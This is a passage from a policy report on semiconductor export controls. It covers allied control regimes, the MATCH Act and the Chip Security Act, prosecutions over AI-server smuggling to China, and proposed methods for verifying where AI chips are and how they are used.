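| Japan | International lists; can add items alone | List of organisations linked mainly to WMD | WMD | WMD |
| South Korea | International lists; since 2024, possibly those of smaller groups | List based on UN sanctions | WMD | WMD |
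| Taiwan | Own lists; 12 categories of chipmaking equipment need a licence for China | Own list of restricted buyers | WMD | WMD at most |

The entry for Taiwanese services is uncertain because the survey's comparison table shows a power linked to WMD, while its chapter on Taiwan lists none.

All five can put an AI chip or a lithography machine on a control list, though South Korea may have to find other countries willing to do the same. None can easily copy the rest of the American system. The Netherlands has no equivalent of the Entity List with which to single out SMIC, and neither it nor Germany can create one through ordinary export control law. German officials told Allen and Goldston that restrictions on a particular country would require sanctions. EU sanctions require unanimity among member governments, so one government friendly to Beijing could block them.

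The EU can make member states require a licence for goods on the common list, but a national authority may approve every application. The EU also publishes the items that individual members control on their own, which should help other members adopt the same controls. But poor consultation and differences between national laws make this harder, and a machine that needs a licence in one member state may not need one in another.

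The survey found that no ally had publicly placed US-style end-user controls on Chinese AI or chip companies. In June 2025, after the survey, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese suppliers need a licence to sell them controlled goods. Taiwan was already the partial exception among the allies, because its equipment controls name China.

### Authority, capacity and will

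A government may fail to match American controls because it lacks the legal authority, lacks the capacity to enforce them, or does not want to. Allen and Goldston argue that all three matter, and their recommendations to the United States and its allies address each one. Distinguishing them is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A lack of legal authority explains less of the allies' delay than the table might suggest. The Netherlands and Japan acted under existing laws in 2023 and could have done so sooner. Allen and Goldston conclude that a lack of authority can't be the whole explanation, but they leave open whether poor American diplomacy or allied reluctance was to blame.

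South Korea did have a legal obstacle, because its Foreign Trade Act tied controls to the lists of the established international regimes. In August 2024, an amendment added "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which may allow Seoul to adopt controls agreed by a smaller group of countries. By March 2025 it had not done so for advanced chip technology. The amendment does not change South Korea's commercial interests in China. About 60% of its chip exports, worth $66 billion, went to customers in China in 2022, although that figure includes companies such as Apple that assemble products there. Samsung and SK Hynix also committed more than $20 billion to factories in China in 2020 and 2021.

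Germany was willing to restrict some products and slow to restrict others under the same government and laws. In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked it to stop Zeiss from shipping optical components for advanced chip production to China, and that Berlin was reluctant. Four months later Germany added wafer-inspection and dry-etching equipment to its national control list. German officials told Allen and Goldston that they had done this to align with American controls.

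Taiwan struggles more with enforcement. It has many laws protecting its chip industry, yet TSMC's chips reached Huawei through another customer. A Taiwanese research institute also found that Bitmain, a Chinese chip designer, had used remote engineers in Taiwan. With their help, and with Taiwanese manufacturing and packaging, Bitmain built AI chips that were subject to controls. The engineers didn't have to move to China, so travel checks would have missed them. Catching such an arrangement takes investigators who can identify an engineer's real employer.

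### Persuasion

The United States has had some success changing allied policy by explaining the military risk. In 2019 the first Trump administration reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence on what China could do with ASML's most advanced machines, and the Netherlands agreed to keep the machines out of China. The following year an internal Dutch defence ministry memo concluded that continued exports of advanced chip technology would raise the chance of a NATO country facing advanced weapons. The memo also mentioned Washington's "emphatic appeal".

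Evidence of military risk also helps because it fits allied law. Under Article 9, a Dutch minister can restrict a machine to protect public security, and Japan's trade law refers to international peace and security. Neither provision mentions keeping the United States ahead in AI. When an American commerce secretary says the goal is to stop China from catching up, a Dutch minister has a harder time defending the same control as a security measure, and ASML can more easily describe it as industrial policy.

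However, persuading allies takes time. After the United States announced its controls in October 2022, Japan took about nine months to begin enforcing matching ones, and the Netherlands took nearly eleven. That is much faster than working through Wassenaar, but it left enough time for the stockpiling of 2023. The resulting controls also tend to be narrower than Washington wanted, because each government decides how far to go based on its own evidence and interests. The advantage is that the officials who must enforce the controls support them.

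### A club of supplier states

Another possibility is a standing group limited to countries that supply important chip technology. A Cold War precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. Unlike its successor, Wassenaar, COCOM had a common adversary and did not include that adversary's partners.

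Members of a club could avoid the disadvantage of acting first by agreeing to start their controls on the same date. If Japan alone restricted etching machines, Lam Research would take orders from its Japanese rival, Tokyo Electron. If only the United States did, Tokyo Electron would gain the orders instead. Each government would therefore prefer the other to move first, and neither would gain much security by moving alone. A joint decision could also deny Chinese buyers the months of warning they had in 2023, if the members kept their plans secret.

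Members would be fairly easy to choose, because the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply most of the products that China would find hardest to replace. South Korea's amended law seems well suited to such a group. But giving Taiwan a formal seat could be awkward, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Taiwan is not an official member of any of the four existing regimes, but it copies their control lists.

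A smaller group would still have to agree, which is the harder problem. If it worked by consensus, the country with the most business to lose would limit how strict the controls could be, much as Russia can at Wassenaar, though for different reasons. Under majority voting, the Netherlands could be outvoted on controls affecting a company that accounts for a large share of its technology exports. Members might have to compensate one another for lost sales, perhaps through research funding or purchase commitments.

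COCOM also shows that joining an export control group does not ensure compliance. In 1987 American intelligence discovered that Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, had broken COCOM rules by selling the Soviet Union milling machines and software that helped its submarine programme. Under pressure from the United States and other allies, Japan amended its trade law and set up a centre to advise exporters. Much of the export control system that Japan used in 2023 dates from that episode.

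In that case, American pressure led to lasting improvements in Japan's controls. But Japan had already accepted the rule that the United States was asking it to enforce, whereas the United States is now pressing the Netherlands over a rule the Dutch reject.

### The MATCH Act

Before the MATCH Act, the United States was already using the foreign direct product rule as an incentive for allies to adopt similar controls. When BIS widened the rule in December 2024, it included South Korean equipment and memory because it found that Seoul lacked "equivalent controls". South Korea could win an exemption by adopting them. The MATCH Act would make this approach a legal duty with a timetable. ChinaTalk describes the act's two aims as preserving the core of the existing equipment controls and bringing allied rules into line with them.

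The US House of Representatives draft dated 27 March 2026 sets out the following steps:

| Time after the bill becomes law | What must happen |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Officials begin talks with every allied country that makes the covered equipment |
| 60 days | They give Congress a list of covered equipment and plants |
| 90 days | They brief Congress on the talks and on possible incentives for allies |
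| 150 days | They certify that all the allies have acted, or name those that have not and extend American controls to them |
| Up to 240 days | The latest deadline if officials grant the single 90-day extension |
| 5 years | The Act expires |

Officials could grant the extension only if they certified that an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and that waiting served national security despite the risk of stockpiling.

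That risk is considerable, because at their estimated 2024 rate Chinese companies could buy about 37 immersion lithography machines in 150 days and 59 in 240, even without rushing their orders. The grace period makes the bill more acceptable to allies, but it also gives China time to prepare, as it did in 2023.

The draft would cover equipment and components that China and other countries of concern cannot make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Some tools would have to be on the list whatever their performance, including all immersion lithography machines, tools for making the vertical connections in high-bandwidth memory, machines that deposit cobalt, and cryogenic etching equipment, which cuts deep holes at very low temperatures. Exporters would face a policy of denial across China, except at existing foreign-owned plants.

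The chipmaking groups SMIC, Changxin, Yangtze Memory, Huawei and Hua Hong would face much wider restrictions. Allies would have to stop sending their plants any item that the United States could bring under its export regulations, including ordinary parts. The same would apply to every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment and to many subsidiaries and partners of all these companies. This would address the shell-company problem, but some of the wording is very broad. The draft also covers any plant that has ever manufactured "at the direction of" Huawei, without specifying that the plant must be in China. Read literally, this could include a TSMC plant in Taiwan that made Huawei's chips before 2020, which the drafters presumably did not intend.

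If an ally did not comply in time, the administration could claim jurisdiction over that country's machines directly or restrict the use of American components they need, such as Cymer's light sources. The draft sets the threshold for American content at zero, so even a small controlled component could bring a foreign machine under US rules.

An ally could avoid these measures by adopting its own controls or others with "the same practical effect". Under this wording, the Netherlands could keep its country-neutral law and refuse licences for China. American officials could then lift the extra controls, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its own. Controls on the five groups would be harder to match because Dutch law has no end-user list. The Dutch could refuse licences for machines and parts already on their control list, but would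 need another legal basis to restrict unlisted ones.

### From the first draft to the defence bill

Members of both parties introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026. Allies and American technology companies soon opposed it, and its supporters removed some of the restrictions, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026) reported in mid-April that the revised version still restricted immersion lithography machines country-wide.

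The spring revision dropped the new country-wide ban on cryogenic etching equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes this as a small concession, because BIS already restricts that equipment when it is going to advanced chip plants. The revision kept the five named groups, the 150-day deadline and the power to extend the foreign direct product rule.

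The softened MATCH Act in the defence bill text of 8 December is not yet law. McGuire says it keeps the ban on using American technology in exports of several advanced tools. Other provisions of the March draft may have been removed.

The bill would mainly affect sales of older immersion machines to China and supplies to Chinese plants that already have them. Shepardson and Freifeld report that Representative Michael Baumgartner, who supports the bill, said it would stop China from buying the world's most advanced chipmaking equipment. That overstates the change, because ASML has never shipped its extreme ultraviolet machines there. Much of the bill's recent momentum also comes from the controversy over Nvidia and smuggled chips, which has little bearing on whether the Netherlands should restrict lithography machines.

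### The Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government objects mainly to the MATCH Act's reach beyond US borders. It holds that each country should decide its own export policy. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners", as quoted in Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). The government also cited the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

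Dutch members of parliament have sided with the government. Some have called for protective measures at European level, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Maroš Šefčovič, the European trade commissioner, said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. IO+ reported that Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, then planned talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December to try to stop the bill.

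The bill's stated aims are to work closely with allies, close gaps that adversaries are exploiting and give companies a "level global playing field". American toolmakers already face restrictions that their Dutch and Japanese competitors do not, and the bill would apply its new equipment controls to American companies too. An ally would have at least 150 days to write its own rules, and the United States could lift its jurisdiction afterwards.

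This answers the complaint about unfair treatment of companies better than the one about sovereignty. The Netherlands could choose only the legal form of its controls, because Washington would already have chosen the result. Dutch ministers might find the evidence for stricter controls convincing and still refuse to adopt them under a foreign deadline. But the Netherlands has had years to restrict the remaining immersion machines voluntarily, and supporters of the bill can fairly say that more talks without a deadline might lead to more delay.

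A deadline could also backfire. If Dutch officials stopped sharing information about suspicious buyers, the United States might gain formal control over ASML's sales but lose some of its ability to detect diversion. European companies would have a new reason to replace American components, although ASML could not quickly replace everything Cymer makes.

### ASML's objection

ASML argues that the bill would help its future competitors. Roger Dassen, its finance chief, said in October 2026 that limits on sales would push Chinese companies to build their own machines faster, Stanciuc reports. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible. A Chinese plant that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its production on an unproven domestic machine. If it cannot buy from ASML, it may have to use one, which would give the domestic toolmaker revenue and experience.

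The drafters tried to meet this objection by concentrating on equipment that China cannot yet make well in volume. For such equipment, a ban should hurt Chinese chipmakers more in the short term than it helps Chinese toolmakers improve. But the March draft relies on an assessment of China's abilities on the day the bill becomes law. If a Chinese company produced a good immersion machine two years later, ASML would still be unable to sell its own, and the control would protect the Chinese company from competition. Officials could not remove immersion machines from the list, because the draft names them. The five-year expiry date would limit this problem but not solve it.

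### American reversals and allied trust

The United States is asking the Netherlands to give up sales that the Dutch government considers lawful and safe, but has reversed its own restrictions on Nvidia's H20 and H200. A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should lose business to keep China from making the kind of AI chips that Nvidia has permission to sell there.

In letters to the Dutch parliament, Sjoerdsma argued that countries should be responsible for their own export controls. A reader whose comment was published by ChinaTalk thought this position was more persuasive when Washington could not settle on its own policy. The reader also wrote that the US executive branch had not substantially updated its controls since December 2024, which overlooks the foundry rule of January 2025.

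Other reversals could have the same effect. BIS has suspended its rule on the affiliates of listed companies until January 2027, so an ally that adopted a similar rule now would be stricter than the United States. The AI Diffusion Rule annoyed European officials even before its withdrawal. In January 2025 Šefčovič and fellow commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the EU should be able to buy American AI chips "without limitations", because the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. But the main equipment-supplying countries were all in the rule's exempt tier, so it probably mattered less to them than to countries such as Poland.

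There is little direct evidence that these changes have made allies less cooperative. The Dutch government publicly objects to the MATCH Act on grounds of sovereignty and harm to ASML, and it would probably do so even if American chip policy had been consistent. The reversals have mostly concerned chips, while American equipment controls have been steadier. But an ally considering a costly restriction has to ask whether Washington will trade away its own version in the next negotiation with Beijing, leaving American companies free to take the orders that the ally's companies gave up.

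The MATCH Act could ease that worry. A president can drop a BIS rule within weeks, as happened with the software controls in July 2025, but needs Congress to repeal a statute. An ally that matched a statutory control would have more reason to expect American companies to remain under it for the full five years. However, the same bill also threatens to override allied law.

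## Checking who has the chips and where they are

Even if every allied country adopted the same controls, officials would still have to find out where the chips went after the sale. An AI chip may change hands several times, often outside the United States, before anyone switches it on. End-use monitoring means checking, before and after export, who holds a chip, where it is and what the holder does with it.

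### From Nvidia to the data centre

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several routes that chips take from Nvidia to a working data centre. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy complete servers from companies such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, which build them around Nvidia's chips. Others go through distributors and resellers. The few big distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely deal with the final customer. They instead supply resellers, a large and loose network of smaller firms around the world.

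Each company in the supply chain mainly knows its own customer. Nvidia may know that it sold 1,000 chips to a server builder, and the server builder may know that it sold 125 eight-chip machines to a distributor. But perhaps only a reseller in Kuala Lumpur has spoken to the company that will run the machines. If that company resells them, its suppliers may never find out.

Legal responsibility weakens along the chain too. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. BIS interprets knowledge fairly broadly. A seller who sees a red flag, such as an order that makes no sense for the customer's business, must ask questions. Sellers also may not deliberately stay ignorant, for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing their plans. But a seller who asked the usual questions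 and saw nothing odd is probably not liable, even if the chips end up in China.

A foreign reseller is also liable, because US export law still applies to the goods after they leave the country. BIS can fine a Malaysian company on its own authority, but a criminal case against the company's managers requires an indictment and usually an extradition. Investigators may also need the company's records and access to its premises. Avellar and Grunewald think tracking chips this far may be impractical without formal cooperation from the foreign government. The United States can most easily punish the American companies at the start of the supply chain, which often know least about where the chips ended up.

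### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent case by value involves servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send servers with advanced AI chips to China without a licence. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker.

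According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. False records allegedly presented the company as the final user. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The $2.5 billion figure is the value of everything the company bought, though news reports sometimes describe the whole amount as smuggled.

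Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, whom they accuse of using his companies to hide orders for Chinese customers and for Megaspeed, a Singapore company. AFP reported in *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) that Liaw was awaiting trial and that Chang and Shao were still at large. Super Micro said in March that the indictment named neither the company nor its chief executive (Fortune, 2026).

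The authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian server business Earthmade Computer, on 1 October 2026. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice accuses him of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China, and an FBI official said in the announcement that the buyer was the Chinese government. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that the alleged shipments went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. One order was for 27 servers at a total of about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each.

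The Earthmade indictment also alleges that two Malaysian shipping companies paid the business more than $176 million between January and October 2024. A shipping company has no obvious use for so many AI servers. If the allegation is true, a bank or an auditor could have spotted the problem at the time. Lui is charged with conspiracy to violate export laws, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money, but has not been tried.

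Prosecutors have also brought several smaller cases. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), an engineering paper on locating chips, reports that prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals in August 2025 over shipments that allegedly ran from October 2022 to July 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against four people in a Florida case (*U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). In another case, it alleges that three people sought millions of dollars' worth of chips to send to China through Thailand (*Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*). Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are among the five countries for which BIS began requiring licences in November.

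Prosecutions are a poor measure of how much smuggling occurs, because they include only what investigators found. But they do show how late smuggling is discovered. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that investigators in the Los Angeles and Earthmade cases worked from shipping and payment records, months or years after the smuggling took place. By then the chips could have been used extensively in China.

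Diversion may also involve people inside the manufacturer, not just a long chain of resellers. If the charges in the Super Micro-linked case are true, a board member of the manufacturer helped plan the diversion and deceived his own company's compliance team.

### How well the checks work

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten checks, which they think could be in place within about a year, by how hard they would be to evade. They consider three kinds of evader: well-funded state-linked buyers, companies that hide behind shell firms, and brokers who exist to supply banned customers. A "high" rating means that all three would find the check hard to evade. "Medium" means that a sophisticated evader could get round it, and "low" means that an evader with moderate resources could. The ratings are based on the two researchers' judgement, not on tests.

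| Check | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening customers | Medium | Not invasive | Exporter or auditor |
| Auditing the exporter's screening | Medium | Not invasive | Auditor, with BIS review |
| Tracing documents | Low | Not invasive | Exporter, auditor or BIS |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Auditor or BIS |
| Video inspection | Medium | Relatively invasive | Auditor or BIS |
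| Short-notice return of chips | High | Relatively invasive | Auditor or BIS, with the chip's owner |
| Location by signal delay | High | Not invasive | Chipmaker, with exporters or users |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low | Not invasive | Auditor |

The remaining check, on how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer, matters mainly for remote access.

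### Customer screening and document tracing

Exporters already collect basic facts about a customer, such as its address, date of incorporation and financial statements. Avellar and Grunewald propose that for risky orders, exporters also identify the customer's real owners, its directors and the place where the chips will run. The exporter would then check these names against the Entity List and other US lists of restricted parties. Commercial software can do most of this work by searching company registers, so the cost per customer should be small compared with the price of a large order.

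Such a search might reveal that a new company in Singapore has the same director as a listed company in Beijing. But its results depend on the quality of the data, and a well-hidden owner may not appear in any register. Screening also happens before the sale, so BIS cannot use it to detect that an apparently respectable buyer resold its servers six months later.

In document tracing, an auditor picks some chips at random after export and follows them through invoices, shipping records and warehouse receipts. If a dealer received 200 servers but the data centre's records show only 150, someone has to account for the other 50. Language models could read much of the paperwork cheaply. BIS already has the authority to review such records, though it is unclear how systematically it does so.

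The low rating for document tracing seems right, because documents are easy to forge. Prosecutors allege false paperwork in both the Super Micro-linked and Earthmade cases. Avellar and Grunewald see tracing mainly as a way to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to banned customers. Following each chip through every resale would involve too many companies and countries.

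### Inspections

In an on-site inspection, officials or auditors visit a data centre, count the chips and compare a sample of serial numbers with the export records. Staff and travel make these inspections expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports.

Inspectors also need to know how many chips should be in a particular building today. BIS's licence and export filings show only how many a customer has received over time. The usual record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, but data centres in BIS's validated end-user programme must keep them and report to BIS twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending the requirement to other data centres.

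In the Super Micro-linked indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, which looked real but did not work, to deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff after the real servers had gone to China. The manufacturer carried out an audit in August 2025, and some of the same dummies allegedly appeared again for a Commerce Department inspection.

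A better inspection would include switching the chips on and testing them. AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that they can use when powered to prove their identity, which is much stronger evidence than a serial number on a sticker. Avellar and Grunewald also want inspectors to confirm in advance who will show them round, because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Their high rating for inspections makes sense if inspectors carry out these checks, but not if they only count boxes.

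Video inspections cost less than in-person ones. The data centre can install fixed cameras, or an employee can walk through the building with a camera while an auditor gives directions. The data centre could stage the scene or use AI-generated video. To reduce this risk, the auditor can make unpredictable requests, such as asking the employee to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Fixed cameras can film one another and digitally sign their footage. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses cameras in tamper-indicating containers to monitor nuclear material between visits.

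The IAEA's history also shows the limits of inspections. Its early system relied heavily on visits to particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Chip inspections have a similar weakness, since an inspector in Johor who discovers that 500 servers are missing won't learn from the visit where in China they are.

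### Short-notice return requests

Under Avellar and Grunewald's most unusual proposal, BIS or an auditor would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check the chips and return them. An owner who could not produce them would face an investigation.

A small sample can reveal a large diversion. If a fraction f of an owner's chips is missing, the chance that n randomly chosen chips are all still there is:

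(1 − f)ⁿ

If a fifth of the chips are missing (roughly the ratio of $510 million to $2.5 billion in the Super Micro-linked case), 20 requests for randomly chosen chips have about a 1% chance of selecting only chips that are still there. If only 1% are missing, that chance rises to 82%, and BIS would need about 300 requests to have a 95% chance of detecting the loss. Twenty requests are almost as informative for 100,000 chips as for 1,000. The same arithmetic applies when an inspector tests random chips on site. A check that catches large diversions but misses small ones is acceptable because export controls are mainly about quantity.

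The disruption should be modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, an operator of 10,000 chips already replaces about 45 a year. BIS could also lend owners spare chips while it examined theirs.

But the scheme needs a central register of chips and their owners, which BIS does not have. Keeping the register accurate after foreign resales would require help from resellers and their governments. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

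Two days might also be long enough to bring a single chip back from a neighbouring country, though bringing back 20 at once would be harder. No export control agency has tried return requests, so their high rating is more speculative than the rating for inspections.

### Outside auditors

Private auditors could do much of this checking. They could trace shipments, visit data centres and verify that exporters screened their customers. BIS would accredit the auditors and review the riskiest cases itself. No accreditation system exists yet, but BIS already relies on independent laboratories to test the H200s it licenses for China.

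Auditors could be especially useful where a company's own sales staff want a suspicious order to go through. But the audits would depend on exporters reporting which customers had bought enough chips to need one, and a dishonest exporter could leave some out. Avellar and Grunewald propose that a BIS computer system compare the reports with licences and shipping records to find the missing customers.

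Another danger is that lenient auditors would win more business if exporters could choose their own. BIS could reduce this risk by assigning auditors itself or by withdrawing accreditation from those that repeatedly missed violations. Either step would take some of the BIS staff time that auditors are supposed to save.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a message quickly. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The signature shows which chip replied, and the response time sets an upper limit on how far the chip can be from the server.

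Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go both ways, so:

Maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. It may be much closer, because cables take detours and equipment adds delays.

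Whether a chip's reply time can show that it is outside China depends on where the server is. The nearest part of China to Singapore, ignoring disputed islands, is Hainan, almost 2,000 kilometres away. A chip there would need about 20 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out China. Bangkok is a little over 800 kilometres from the southern tip of Yunnan province, so a server in Bangkok would have to require a reply within about 8 milliseconds to exclude China. Using several servers narrows down the chip's location further.

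Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the firmware, the basic software built into the chip, would cost less than $1 million to develop, and that a network of servers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year to run. At the price in the Earthmade indictment, $12.5 million would buy about 44 AI servers. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100.

Nvidia is developing its own version, which uses communication delays between the chips and servers that Nvidia runs. It will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Nvidia's fleet-management software is optional, and Rajaraman and colleagues note that the data centre's operator can disable or remove it. An honest operator could use it to prove where its chips are, but a smuggler would not install it. If BIS made the software a condition of a licence, a chip that stopped reporting would at least give officials a reason to investigate.

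### Objections to location checks

Critics worry that smugglers could fake a chip's location. A reply cannot travel faster than light, but genuine replies vary in speed because they pass through ordinary software and the public internet. The checker has to accept the slower ones, and each extra millisecond allowed gives a smuggler time to relay a signal over about 100 kilometres of fibre. If genuine replies took between 3 and 9 milliseconds, a smuggler might be able to hide up to 600 kilometres of extra distance. Anyone who gained control of a landmark server could also falsify its measurements.

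Placing more servers near likely smuggling routes allows stricter limits on reply time, and registering each chip at a particular site makes an odd reply easier to notice. Rajaraman and colleagues propose building a 5G radio into the chip's package so that replies bypass the owner's software. In their simulations, the variation in the timing of honest replies fell to 2.6 milliseconds, and the system rejected every reply relayed from 300 kilometres away. But their design needs new hardware and a private 5G network at every site, so it would not help with chips already in use. For those chips, signal delay is probably good at exposing careless smuggling but less reliable against a state with its own fibre network, so a rating of "high" may be generous.

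A chip also cannot respond until someone installs it and connects it to a network. Diversion often happens earlier, while servers are in transit or in a warehouse, and Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method would not detect it. A deadline could help. If owners had to get every chip online at its registered site within, say, 60 days of delivery, BIS could send an inspector to look for any that had not responded. The chips might be in China by then, but BIS would learn of the loss in months rather than years.

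The privacy risk is limited because the server does not need access to what the chip is computing. But a record of every chip's location would show where a company runs its data centres and how fast it is expanding. If Nvidia ran the servers, it would hold this information about all its customers, some of which design competing chips.

Foreign buyers may also fear that the system gives the United States hidden access to their computers. Chinese officials have already questioned Nvidia about the H20's security. A location check need not read the owner's data or switch off the chip, but a buyer cannot easily confirm that the firmware does nothing else. Some proposals would go further. Rajaraman and colleagues' design lets a chip compute only while it has a valid permission from the checker. A government that relied on such chips would have good reason to worry about who issued the permissions.

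This fear could cost Nvidia lawful sales, and not only in China. A company in Germany or Saudi Arabia that has no intention of smuggling chips may still dislike one that sends data to an American server. Publishing the firmware for outside experts to examine would reassure some buyers. Strictly separating location checks from control over the chip's operation would probably reassure more of them.

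### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent to or within any foreign country. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has diverted the chip.

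The bill, often described as a chip-tracking law, would let Commerce decide whether chips must report their location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections and statements by companies as alternatives. If Commerce accepted companies' statements, the law would add little to the paperwork that smugglers allegedly already falsify.

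Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones. A company that knows when inspectors are coming has time to prepare. The allegations in the Super Micro-linked case support this, but they also suggest that surprise inspections would not be enough. If thousands of dummy servers were already available, even inspectors who arrived unannounced would have had to test whether the machines worked.

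In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately said it could meet them. "They never put anything in writing," he added, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own development work are better evidence than Foster's account. They suggest that basic location checks are feasible, but don't show how well the checks would withstand a determined attempt to cheat.

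Negotiators included the Chip Security Act in the text of the defence bill released on 8 December. Techkoll reported that the text would go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to final votes in both chambers. The Act was not yet law on 9 December. If it passes by the end of the year with the committee's deadline unchanged, Commerce will have until late 2027 to impose the requirement.

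### Why use is harder to verify than location

A chip's location is easier to verify than its use. A chip is in only one place at a time, and the chip itself can be used to help confirm where. Its use depends on the software it runs, which can change overnight. Military and civilian uses can also be hard to tell apart, since training a model to plan an army's supply routes involves much the same calculations as training one to plan a supermarket's deliveries.

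The simplest check is to compare a customer's stated use for the chips with its normal business. If a small biology laboratory orders enough chips for a large AI company, the seller should ask why. The check costs little, but Avellar and Grunewald give it a low rating because a front company can adopt a line of business that explains the order.

Technical checks can show some of what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. That result applies to operators who cooperate, and researchers have not systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work. Even a correct result would show only that a customer was training a model, not what the model was for. Electricity use alone is even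 less informative, because a climate simulation can draw power in much the same way.

Another idea is to put a meter in the chip to count its calculations. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take leading chip companies 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. A meter could help enforce a limit on how much computing a customer does. It would be less useful against weapons work, since some of the most worrying projects may not need unusually large amounts of computing power.

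BIS has some chance of finding out whether a chip is in China, but much less chance of finding out whether a chip there is used only for civilian work.

### BIS's enforcement budget

BIS enforces controls on many kinds of dual-use goods, including AI chips. Congress gave the whole agency $191 million for fiscal 2024, and the Trump administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. The company in the Super Micro-linked case allegedly spent more than five times the requested amount on servers in two years.

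Avellar and Grunewald doubt that $450 million would fully close the gap between BIS's resources and its duties, and they say BIS's technology is outdated. They therefore favour checks that private companies can carry out without a large increase in government staff. Chipmakers could run a location network mostly by themselves. But return requests would need trained people at embassies, and on-site inspections would need trained people in the field.

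Better checks would also create more work for the government. An auditor can report that 500 servers are missing, but only BIS can fine the company that lost them, and only the Justice Department can bring charges and seek an extradition.

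## Restricting remote access to chips through cloud services

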